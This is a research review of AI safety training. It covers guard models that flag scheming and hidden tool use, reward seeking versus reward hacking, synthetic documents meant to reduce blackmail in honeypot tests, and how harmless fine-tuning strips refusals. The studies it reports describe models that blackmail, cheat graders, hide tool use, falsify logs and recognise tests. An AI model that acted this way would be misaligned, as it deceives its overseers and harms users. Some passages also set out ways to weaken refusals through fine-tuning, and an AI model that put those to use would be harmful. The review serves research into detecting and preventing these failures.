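A study of guard models, which read conversations and flag unsafe ones, isolates variety better than any of these experiments. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models on about 85,000 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. They measured how many examples of the excluded failures each guard caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

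To test variety, they added some of the excluded failures to the training data. This creates a problem, because two failures may resemble each other. A guard trained on one kind of deception about tools, for example, will probably catch more of another kind. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues therefore compared two ways of using the same six additional failures to detect a seventh:

- Six separate guards each trained on one additional failure, and a conversation counted as caught if any of them flagged it.
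- One guard trained on all six together.

Both methods benefit from similarities between failures, so if the single guard catches more, learning from a varied mixture must have helped. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations that guards based on Gemma 2 9B caught.

| Failure left out of training | Original guard | Any of six guards | One guard, six failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
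| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hiding tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Varied data clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool use, but not with jailbreaks or flattery, and the guard still missed nearly all insecure code. Across six models of different sizes and families, the single guard always did better on scheming but did worse on jailbreaks in five. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues concluded that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone to catch unfamiliar failures.

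However, the comparison may slightly understate the value of variety. Each of the six separate guards can wrongly flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the single guard is limited to 1%. Variety may therefore have helped a little on flattery, where the scores were equal, but the difference in limits wouldn't explain the near-total failure on insecure code.

The guard study's percentages don't carry over to Claude, because a guard only has to recognise bad behaviour, whereas an agent has to avoid it while pursuing a goal. The study does weaken the general claim that more varied safety data produces broad generalisation. Whether more variety helps seems to depend on the failure, and nobody can check that in advance for a failure they haven't thought of.

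### Variety can also favour reward seeking

Even if varied training makes a model's habits more general, they may not be the habits developers want. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward seeking.

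Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward seeking from reward hacking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means scoring well by doing something the designers didn't intend, whereas a reward-seeking model reasons about what will score well and does it, which may be what the designers wanted. For example, a reward-seeking model might decide not to cheat on a programming test only because the grader would probably notice, and in training it would look just like an honest model.

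Variety in training environments could matter because it favors practice of habits that work everywhere over habits that work in only one place. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts in training. If all of them take place in one environment, the model can practice a habit that works only there on every attempt. If training spreads them over 100 environments, the model can practice each such local habit on only about ten attempts, but it can still practice a habit that works everywhere on all 1,000. Asking what the grader wants and asking what would be honest are both general habits, so variety could strengthen either one.

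*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, describes the competition in more detail. It divides a model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on local skills. Each approach improves with use, and some of the improvement carries over to similar environments. With enough environments, reasoning about reward eventually dominates if it starts with an advantage in skill and its improvement carries over at least as well as that of local skills. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more environments it needs.

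The result depends heavily on those two conditions, and the toy model also assumes that getting better at one way of doing a task doesn't help with the other. A reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely but has nothing to do with reward seeking. Careful ethical reasoning also transfers widely and is unrelated to reward seeking. The theory therefore predicts an advantage for general strategies, and reward seeking is only one candidate.

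The Price equation, borrowed from evolutionary biology, gives a more exact account of which traits spread. In its simplest form, it is

change in the average trait = Cov(z, w),

where z measures how strongly a response shows the trait, w is the factor by which training changes that response's probability, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Suppose half of a model's responses consider the grader (z = 1) and half don't (z = 0). If one round of training multiplies the probability of the responses that consider the grader by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.8, the covariance is 0.1, and the trait rises from 50% to 60%.

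*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation in simulated training and found that it tracked the rise and fall of traits very closely. A trait that no response showed could not spread, however well it would have scored. This suggests that the advice data could be useful even when reinforcement learning follows it, because supervised examples could make ethical deliberation common from the start and so give later training something to reinforce. But later training will reinforce deliberation only where it goes with higher scores, and the same is true of thoughts about the grader. Kutasov and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

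Direct evidence on whether reinforcement learning increases reward seeking is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each copy that its grader favored one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Copies from later stages more often did what the grader favored. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such increase.

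Both experiments compared different amounts of reinforcement learning, so neither tests the prediction about variety. The honeypot scores can't test it either, because a reward-seeking model that recognised the blackmail scenario as a test would also not blackmail Kyle.

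## Does training on documents about well-behaved AI have lasting effects?

Anthropic's advice data consisted of conversations, but Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on ordinary documents. They concluded from the blackmail tests that a model falls back on its pretraining text in situations its safety training doesn't cover. If so, adding text about AIs that behave well should improve its behaviour even in those situations.

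In synthetic document training, a language model writes articles, stories and reports that resemble pretraining text, and the model being trained learns to predict them as it would any other text. These documents describe how AIs behave and don't need to include a user or an assistant. Li and colleagues instead inserted safety judgments into pretraining text, each rating the passage before it. Developers can mix synthetic documents into pretraining from the start or add them afterwards in a shorter stage called midtraining, before the model learns to hold conversations.

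### Pretraining on good and bad AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on web text without the roughly 9% of documents that matched a list of AI-related terms. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The AI acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

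The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers drew 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety. For each of these, they generated an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI behaves well in a similar scenario and about 2,800 in which it behaves badly. They drew the other 1,503 questions from a textbook and generated no documents for them.

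The table gives the share of harmful choices. The last column shows the results after all four models went through the same supervised training on 2.15 million conversations and then the same preference optimisation.

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
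| Ordinary plus bad AIs | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Ordinary plus good AIs | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Documents about good AIs had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions and mostly persisted after chat training. They also worked much better than removing text about AI. The effect of documents about bad AIs is harder to interpret. Random guessing gives 50% on a two-option test, so the rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model had no preference, rather than that it preferred harm.

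The effect of the bad-AI documents also depended on when they were added. When Tice and colleagues added them only in midtraining, the rate of harmful choices rose to 67%, well above chance. After chat training it was 45%, compared with 35% for the model trained only on ordinary text and 27% for the model trained on bad-AI documents throughout pretraining. Early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target, but the researchers did not test this. They trained only one model of each kind, using about 20,000 GPU hours for each, so some of these differences could be random variation.

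Documents about well-behaved AI also worked when they were added only at the end of pretraining. Half a billion tokens of them brought the rate after chat training to 15%, almost as low as the 13% from ten times as many tokens spread over all of pretraining. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model.

It is less certain how far the effect reaches, because the documents closely matched the test. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including classics such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, but it worked far less well. In a discussion of an earlier version of the study, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, one commenter took this as a sign that much of the gain came from the documents' similarity to the questions. The team replied that the stories contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the AI should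 behave. The textbook questions only partly resolve this, because the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format and on overlapping subjects.

The researchers trained the finished models on a further 1.9 million conversations of Python and multiple-choice questions, and the rates of harmful choices barely changed. They did not test reinforcement learning, which now makes up a large part of training at the leading companies.

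### Teaching Claude its constitution

Kutasov and colleagues showed a pretrained model Claude's constitution and had it write stories about an AI that follows the constitution. None of the stories were about blackmail or the other scenarios in the honeypot tests. A base model trained on 14 million tokens of these stories, and then on general conversations, misbehaved less often on those tests than one trained on the conversations alone.

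They then built a much larger collection about the constitution. Claude listed about a hundred types of document and split each into subtypes, one of which was a French podcast known for being sceptical about AI progress. It drafted several documents for each subtype. A fresh copy of Claude rewrote every draft using the constitution as a reference, and a final step scored the results and discarded the weak ones. Some documents criticised the constitution, because a realistic body of writing would include critics, but any words attributed to Claude had to agree with it.

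Kutasov and colleagues report that the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a large set of these documents that emphasised positive stories. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest amount they report, although the smaller sets also differed slightly in content. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Those stories showed characters setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in hard conversations. The researchers don't know whether this psychological content mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have had the same effect.

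Fiction worked for Anthropic but largely failed for Tice and colleagues. In Tice and colleagues' stories, the AI was often a minor character and most of the text was plot and scenery, whereas Anthropic's stories described the AI's reasons for acting. The Claude models are also far more capable than a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and may be better at applying a story to a very different situation.

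One experiment compared training on documents with training on chats. Claude turned each set of documents into chats by writing user questions that lightly rephrased documents could answer, and the researchers trained separate models on each format. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it, but the gap was small on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models learn facts mostly from documents, and that a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach a model that the assistant makes things up. Because the content was nearly identical, this is good evidence that format affects what a model knows. The researchers do not report blackmail scores for the models trained on chats, so the experiment doesn't show whether format affects blackmail.

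A model that knows the constitution may not act on it. Among Anthropic's experimental models, those that recalled more of the constitution also blackmailed less, but training on more text could have separately improved recall and reduced blackmail. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about a Gemini with certain good traits. Early versions could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. After many weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's abilities, training on the documents improved behaviour on most of four unfamiliar tests. Training on conversations that demonstrated the traits improved behaviour on all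 four.

### What survived reinforcement learning at Anthropic

To test whether the benefit lasts, Kutasov and colleagues gave four versions of a model in Claude's small Haiku class the same reinforcement learning, in environments that reward harmlessness. Two versions had trained on the same general conversations, but one of them had trained on the constitution documents first. Only the comparison between these two isolates the effect of the documents. The other two had also trained on the documents first, but then on better conversations, either about harmlessness or about Claude's values.

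The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage over the baseline throughout reinforcement learning. The baseline improved too, so the benefits of the documents and the later training added up.

Readers of the study soon objected that harmlessness training is the kind least likely to undo the effect. One argued that Claude had blackmailed people in the original tests to be helpful, by completing its assigned task. If so, training that rewards a model for finishing tasks is the most likely to bring blackmail back, and the experiment didn't include it. The objection doesn't cast doubt on the 19%, but it means the effect has been shown to persist only through the kind of training that was tested.

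Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic has used these methods in every Claude model released since Opus 4.5, and that those models behaved better even though they were also trained for practical tasks. This is only partial evidence of a lasting effect because, as with any comparison of released models, nobody outside the company can tell how much these methods contributed.

### OpenAI's less encouraging result

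OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), published two months before Anthropic's study, reported a test with the missing kind of reinforcement learning. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one version on 230,000 of the good-AI documents from Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of bad-AI documents. The third version skipped this stage.

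The researchers then trained all three models on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, using supervised training and reinforcement learning. They left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the documents' effects. The three models ended up about equally capable.

As expected, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored best on the multiple-choice questions, and the one trained on documents about badly behaved AI scored worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions. All three models also chose good answers much more often than the original study's models did, which left less room for a difference.

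On five of seven chat tests, the model trained on good documents scored about the same as the one trained on bad documents. The good-document model behaved better on a blackmail test, but the bad-document model behaved better on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs in fields such as health and law. Both did at least as well on every chat test as the model trained on neither set of documents.

The three models' averages did not differ significantly on the agent tests, which measured secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding problems. The model trained on good documents did best on a test for falsifying logs and worst on a test of checking long documents.

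If bad examples can help as much as good ones, the benefit may come from the documents' topic rather than the behaviour they show. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI misbehaviour, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly, makes the issue more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more easily in later training. OpenAI also raises the possibility that a model trained on hundreds of thousands of such scenarios might be quicker to recognise when it is being tested, but did not measure this.

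### Why the two companies may have got different answers

| | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Writing about Claude's constitution, and stories about AIs that follow it | Scenarios in which various AIs choose well or badly |
| Largest amount | About 350 million tokens | About 340 million tokens per version |
| Later training | General conversations, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Supervised and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, without safety training |
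| Comparison | No documents | No documents, and documents with the opposite message |
| Tests | Honeypots, questions about the constitution, an automated audit | Questions close to the documents, seven chat tests, agent tests |
| Model | Claude models of the Haiku and Sonnet classes | A model similar to o4-mini |

Both companies used nearly the same amount of text, so quantity can't explain much of the difference in their results. The results are also closer than the headlines suggest. In both companies' versions of the blackmail test, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did better than the model trained without them. The results differ mainly outside that test, where Anthropic's audit found a broad improvement and OpenAI's chat and agent tests did not.

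Differences between the documents may be one reason the results differ. Anthropic's documents describe a single named character in detail, including the reasons for its choices, and the later training is for a model with the same name. OpenAI's documents describe many fictional AIs, such as a data-centre monitor called Astra, so the training had to generalise from these characters to the model itself.

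OpenAI's extra comparison points to a weakness in Anthropic's design, which has no model trained on documents that discuss AI at equal length but don't recommend good behaviour. Without that model, we can't tell how much of the fall from 65% to 19% came from the constitution's content and how much came from training on any text about AI ethics.

Later training is the other main suspected cause, and Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied it directly in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control group on the same amount of unrelated text. They then trained the models, the largest with about 110 billion parameters, on 8,192 example assignments in which following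 the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

When the researchers tested the largest model on cases where the motives conflict, its choices matched the documents it had been trained on. It chose the charter's crew 90% of the time after the charter documents and the cheapest crew 92% of the time after the profit documents. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which only the profit motive explained the choice. After that change, the model trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents chose the charter's crew 13% of the time, down from 90%. When asked in conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

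This looks like extreme fragility, but the 164 examples changed what the training data meant. Before, both motives explained every example. Afterwards, profit still explained all of them and the charter did not. Bayes' rule shows how quickly that can matter:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the example under one motive ÷ its probability under the other)

Suppose the documents leave a learner with odds of 1,000 to 1 that it should follow the charter rather than seek profit. Suppose also that, when the two conflict, a profit-seeker would pick the cheapest crew 90% of the time and a charter-follower would do so by mistake 10% of the time. Each training example that picks the cheapest crew in such a case then multiplies the odds in favour of profit by 9. Four of these examples multiply the odds by 6,561, which makes profit about 6.6 times as likely as the charter. Examples that fit both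 motives equally well leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. Language models are not exact Bayesians, but on this account documents decide what a model learns only where its later training leaves the question open.

Harmlessness training agrees with the constitution, so it should preserve what the documents taught. Reasoning tasks mostly have no bearing on blackmail, but they can conflict with good behaviour where cheating scores well. This account doesn't fit every result. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of supervised examples, on the same kind of task where both motives favour the same choice, the charter documents' advantage over the control shrank from 34 points to 8. That experiment used a smaller model that answered without a chain of thought, and its control was trained on less text. Versions that did reason often worked through the charter's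 rules, sometimes word for word, but still picked the cheapest crew.

A second experiment is relevant to OpenAI's decision to leave out safety training. Baines and colleagues wrote documents about all seven of the charter's rules, but the later examples demonstrated only five. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Documents can therefore somewhat improve compliance with rules that the examples don't demonstrate, but these models had many examples of the same charter, while OpenAI's model had no examples of safe conduct. Anthropic's general conversations included a small amount of harmlessness data, which may have been enough to connect the character in the documents with the assistant.

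The details of the training probably matter too. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used documents to teach a model that misbehaviour belongs only in a special mode, marked by an invented word. They then trained it on harmful advice given in that mode. Outside the mode, the 120-billion-parameter model gave misaligned responses 17% of the time on a range of broader tests, compared with 41% for one not trained on the documents. The method did not work reliably on models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not stop a Llama model from becoming more generally misaligned when it learned to hack rewards.

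### An experiment that would decide

Anthropic and OpenAI used different documents and different later training, so comparing their results can't separate the effects of the two. Separating them would take a factorial experiment with one base model and three sets of documents of equal length: Anthropic's constitution documents and stories, OpenAI's good-AI scenarios, and writing about AI that takes no position on how it should behave. After training each of the three resulting models on the same general conversations, the researchers would give one copy reinforcement learning for harmlessness and another copy reinforcement learning for reasoning and practical tasks, which makes six models before any repeats. They would run the blackmail test, the agent tests and the audit on all of them before and after reinforcement learning.

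If the constitution documents outperform the scenarios under both kinds of training, the content of the documents explains most of the disagreement. If the effects of both sets last through harmlessness training but fade under the other kind, Anthropic's critics were right about what its experiment left out. If the neutral writing does as well as either set, reading about the problem mattered more than seeing good examples. Testing before reinforcement learning matters because it shows whether an effect faded during that training or was never present in the agent tests. OpenAI's averages after training don't distinguish the two.

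## Which later training removes safety, and what does that reveal?

In Baines and colleagues' experiment, training on 164 examples undid most of what training on 190 million tokens of documents had taught. Losses like this are also evidence about what the earlier training had taught. Suppose a researcher trains two copies of a model that refuses harmful requests, each on a different set of harmless data. If only one copy stops refusing, something that differs between the two sets must have interfered with whatever the refusals depended on. The researcher can also give two models different safety training and then the same later data, to see which stays safe.

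### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Many people fine-tune released models for their own tasks, which can make a model comply with harmful requests even when the new data contains nothing harmful. The effect depends on which harmless examples are used. *What's in Your "Safe" Data?* (2024) selected 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in how the model processed them. After training on these, the model answered more than 70% of harmful test requests, compared with less than 20% after training on random examples. The selected examples were often lists, bullet points or maths questions, so the similarity may have come more from the form of the answers than from their subject.

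Maths also weakened safety the most when Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared three tasks in *Unforgotten Safety*. They gave a Llama 2 base model safety training on 10,000 examples, then trained copies of it on school maths problems, Python programming or classifying sentences from film reviews. Attack success was 66.0% after the maths, 46.4% after the programming and 6.2% after the film reviews. The maths and film sets had 5,000 examples each, but the maths copy probably trained on far more response text because its answers were worked solutions rather than labels.

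Training on the same harmless content can make one model comply with more harmful requests and another with fewer. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated 1,000 harmless English examples into eight other languages and trained six small models on each version. They tested the models on harmful requests in English. Google's Gemma-3-1B complied with 30.2% of the requests before the training, 65.5% after training in English and 76.8% after training in Hindi. Qwen3-0.6B's rate fell from 83.2% to 69.8% after training in English and to 36.5% after training in Hindi, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, so it may simply have become a worse model.

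The difference between the two languages nearly disappeared when the training was gentler. Gemma then complied with 44.1% of the harmful requests after training on English and 44.8% after training on Hindi. A developer therefore can't tell from a harmless dataset's content alone how it will affect a model's safety.

### Direction of change or topic?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that the important feature of later training is whether it moves the model from refusing toward answering. Harmful fine-tuning does this by teaching the model to answer requests it would have refused. Training the model to give ordinary helpful answers to harmless requests it wrongly refuses teaches the same change. If the model refuses both kinds of request out of one general habit, weakening that habit on harmless requests should also weaken it on harmful ones.

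They tried to test this with a two-factor design that varied whether the model tended to refuse the training prompts beforehand and whether the new responses answered or refused them. All the training prompts were harmless. The table gives the average harmfulness of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses to AdvBench after training, on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). Before training, the average was 1.01.

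| Model's earlier tendency | New responses answer | New responses refuse |
|---|---|---|
| To refuse the prompts | 2.82 | 1.00 |
| To answer the prompts | 1.13 | Not run |

The top row does not show that direction matters more than topic, and Wang, Hu and colleagues describe this control as unresolved. The prompts were identical and harmfulness rose only when training moved the model from refusing towards answering, which seems to support the theory. But the models trained to refuse had become nearly useless. In a separate test of 200 harmless requests, one trained on a single fixed refusal refused all of them, and one trained on 154 different refusals still refused 66.5%. Such models would score 1.00 on AdvBench whether or not the theory was right. The helpful answers were also far more varied than the refusals, which is another possible explanation for the difference.

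Better evidence comes from runs in which every new response was an answer. The researchers made four versions of each of 100 harmless prompts and kept the answers the same. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the prompts in the four versions. After training on them, its harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively, compared with 1.00 after training on the original prompts. The content of the answers can't explain this rise.

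Further runs tested whether the model could be trained without changing its general habit of refusing. The model initially refused more than 90% of the prompts in two training sets. In one set, a superficial pattern distinguished the altered prompts, and attack success on AdvBench was 5% after training. The other set had no such pattern, and attack success was 69%. With the pattern available, the model apparently learned a narrow exception and otherwise kept refusing. A third set also lacked the pattern, but the model had initially refused only 33% of its prompts, and attack success was 11%.

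These rates come from single runs and rely on keyword matching, which exaggerates the harm. In the main experiment, 94% of responses had no refusal phrase, but their average harmfulness was only 2.82 out of 5.

Topic may explain part of the effect. Harmless prompts that a model refuses usually sound more like harmful ones, so the versions with higher refusal rates may also have been closer to harmful subjects. The experiments do show that a dataset can pass a check for harmful content and still weaken a model's refusals.

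The harmless half of a boundary pair is often the kind of example that damaged safety here. Training on such examples removed few correct refusals in López-Ávila and colleagues' study of political requests, but that training set also contained thousands of refusals. A developer who tries to reduce over-refusal by training on the harmless half alone may lose many more correct refusals.

### Which refusals last longer?

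*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) varied the refusals in the safety data and kept the later training data the same. The researchers trained three base models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. In one version, the responses to harmful instructions came from a list of stock refusals. In another, a related model wrote a response to each harmful instruction after analysing why it was harmful. The researchers then trained every model on 10,000 more harmless instructions, with no safety examples.

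The table shows the share of AdvBench responses that a judge rated harmful before and after this last step. The final column is the share of safe responses after the step divided by the share before it.

| Model | Refusals in safety data | Harmful before | Harmful after | Safe responses kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock | 49.3% | 74.8% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Explanatory | 28.8% | 58.7% | 58% |
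| Mistral-7B | Stock | 23.9% | 86.5% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | Explanatory | 10.5% | 70.1% | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | Stock | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B | Explanatory | 35.1% | 60.6% | 61% |

Models trained on explanatory refusals were safer both before and after the later training. Their advantage afterwards reflected both a safer start and a slower loss of safety. For Qwen, however, the harmful share rose by more percentage points with explanatory refusals (29.9) than with stock ones (25.6), although the model kept a larger fraction of its safe responses. Llama showed the clearest gain in durability. When the researchers trained the Llama models on school maths instead, the refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% with stock refusals and from 67.7% to 34.2% with explanatory ones.

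Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues think that a model learns a stock refusal like any other fixed sentence, without connecting it to the meaning of the request. They tested this by measuring the gradient at the output layer of a Llama model, which shows how strongly training on a response would change that layer. For the same four harmful prompts, the gradient's length was 58.6 for a stock refusal, 54.4 for an unrelated fixed sentence and 7.3 for explanatory responses. The model already assigned the explanations a fairly high probability, so it needed to change much less to produce them. In longer training runs, models learned the stock refusal and the unrelated sentence almost equally fast.

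Another experiment varied how likely the safe responses were under the model that had written them. The researchers used preference optimisation to train one copy of the model towards the likeliest safe responses and another towards the least likely, both from the same pool of candidates. Immediately afterwards, 14.8% of the first copy's responses and 12.9% of the second's were harmful. After further harmless training, these rates rose to 58.6% and 65.8%, so a developer who tested only before the further training would have chosen the less durable version.

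The difference is small, however, and explanations also differ from stock phrases in ways other than likelihood. The explanatory responses in Llama's safety data averaged 117 words, so the same number of examples gave the model much more safety text. They were also more varied and more closely tied to the request. A good way to check whether length explains the extra durability would be to use Kim and Kim's shortened rationales, which were about as long as stock refusals.

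### The same harmless data, two kinds of safety

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a much larger contrast. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that no longer refused harmful requests. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect harmfulness, and trained the model to produce activations that the probe classified as harmless. They kept updating the probe as the model changed. The training included no examples of refusals.

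On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, one probe-trained model scored 0.09, about the same as the 0.11 of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct. After both were fine-tuned on the same 400 harmless conversations, the probe-trained model scored 0.83 and the original scored 0.12. Three other probe-trained models also lost their safety. But when a fifth of the 400 conversations were harmful, the original's score rose to 0.86.

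The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the probe training made only a small change to a model that would otherwise comply, and that the new data overrode this change. The way the probe-trained models avoided harm may also have contributed. They hardly ever refused outright, and instead reinterpreted the request, for example by giving a recipe when asked about a bomb, or produced broken text. Ordinary conversations train a model to give coherent answers to the question asked, which directly counters both habits but doesn't conflict with refusing.

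Another test gave the opposite ranking. Suppressing the activation directions linked to refusal raised the original model's score from 0.09 to 0.76, but raised the same probe-trained model's score only from 0.13 to 0.17. (Starting scores differ between the two tests because they used different versions of the judge.) The original model's safety evidently depended on a refusal mechanism that training on harmless conversations left intact, while the probe-trained model's safety depended on something else. A model that withstands one kind of change can therefore still be vulnerable to another.

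The result is also a reason to think the other experiments on harmless data may overstate how much safety a commercial model would lose from training on the same data. Alssum and colleagues' Llama 2 model and the three models trained on stock or explanatory refusals had received only brief safety training in a research setting.

### Narrow bad data, broad damage

Training on bad examples from one subject can make a model behave badly across many subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the first reported case, a model fine-tuned on insecure code began to give harmful responses to unrelated messages, even ordinary ones like "I am bored".

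In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether the badness of the examples causes all of the damage. They fine-tuned on chemistry questions from a public forum, pairing each question with either its most upvoted or its most downvoted answer. Downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but upvoted answers caused some too, so part of the effect comes from fine-tuning on chemistry answers of any quality. Without the upvoted set, the researchers would have attributed that part to the bad answers. People wrote both sets, so hidden traces of a teacher model can't explain the result.

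Misalignment also depends on how much a model learns from the data. In most of the runs, misalignment increased as the training loss fell, so one dataset can look more dangerous than another just because the model fitted it more closely. The conference abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that none of the 29 learning-rate schedules tested on one model and dataset produced better alignment at the same or a lower loss.

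Another possible explanation is that narrow training undoes the safety training and returns the model to its pretrained behavior. If so, the misaligned model should do badly on the same questions as the pretrained one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.30 between the two models' scores on about 1,400 everyday questions. One set of scores therefore accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other (0.30² = 0.09), so a return to pretrained behavior can explain only part of the misalignment.

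Similarity between the training data and the test questions predicts the damage better. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences as code, and insecure code as advice, keeping the content as close as they could. Advice led to more misalignment than code, and switching from advice to code alone cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%. The test questions were conversational, so the advice format was closer to them.

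They also measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data, using the model's activations before any bad training. The trained model responded worse to prompts closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the layer that gave the best result, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. The effects of good data seem to spread in a similar way, since Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI worked best when they closely matched the test.

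The format of the bad data also affects what changes inside the model. Earlier researchers found that models misaligned by different datasets shared nearly the same "misalignment direction" in their activations. Li, Dai and colleagues also found similar directions for bad medical and financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77), but nearly unrelated ones for bad medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. This counts against the idea that all bad data activates the same evil personality.

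Fine-tuning a model to misbehave on one task can cause more misbehaviour on other tasks if the pretraining data contained more misbehaviour. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses an artificial world in which each task has a normal and a misaligned version. The researchers varied the share of misaligned versions in pretraining, then fine-tuned the model on the misaligned version of one task. For a hard task, the rate of misaligned answers on other tasks was about 20% of the rate on the trained task at the lowest pretraining share, and about 37% at the highest. A bad behaviour may spread more easily if the model has already learned what it looks like on other tasks.

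### Mixing safety data back in

Developers who control the later training can replay some of the original safety data during it. In Alssum and colleagues' maths experiment, 250 stored safety examples, equal to 5% of the maths data, cut attack success from 66.0% to 0.5%. The method they recommend minimises

(loss on the new task) + λ · ‖f(x) − z‖²,

where x is a stored harmful prompt, f(x) is the model's current scores for the possible next tokens, z is the scores it gave before the new training, and λ is a weight. The second term penalises the model for moving away from its earlier response to a harmful prompt.

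They compared this with methods that do not replay safety examples:

| Method | Attack success | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| Replay of safety examples | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| Keep internal states close to the old ones | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| Limit changes to parameters important for safety | 44.8% | 23.8% |

The third method preserved most of the refusals without showing the model any harmful prompts, because it only compares the old and new models' internal states on the maths problems. Learning maths therefore doesn't have to destroy safety. Much of the loss seems to come from changes to the model that the new task doesn't require, though limiting those changes also reduced accuracy somewhat.

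The method that preserves internal states failed when 20% of the later training data was harmful. Attack success was 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for replay. For this model, replay was almost as effective with 50 safety examples, equal to 1% of the task data, as with 250, equal to 5%. When 10% of the later data was harmful, attack success was 76.7% without protection, 3.5% with 50 safety examples and 2.3% with 250.

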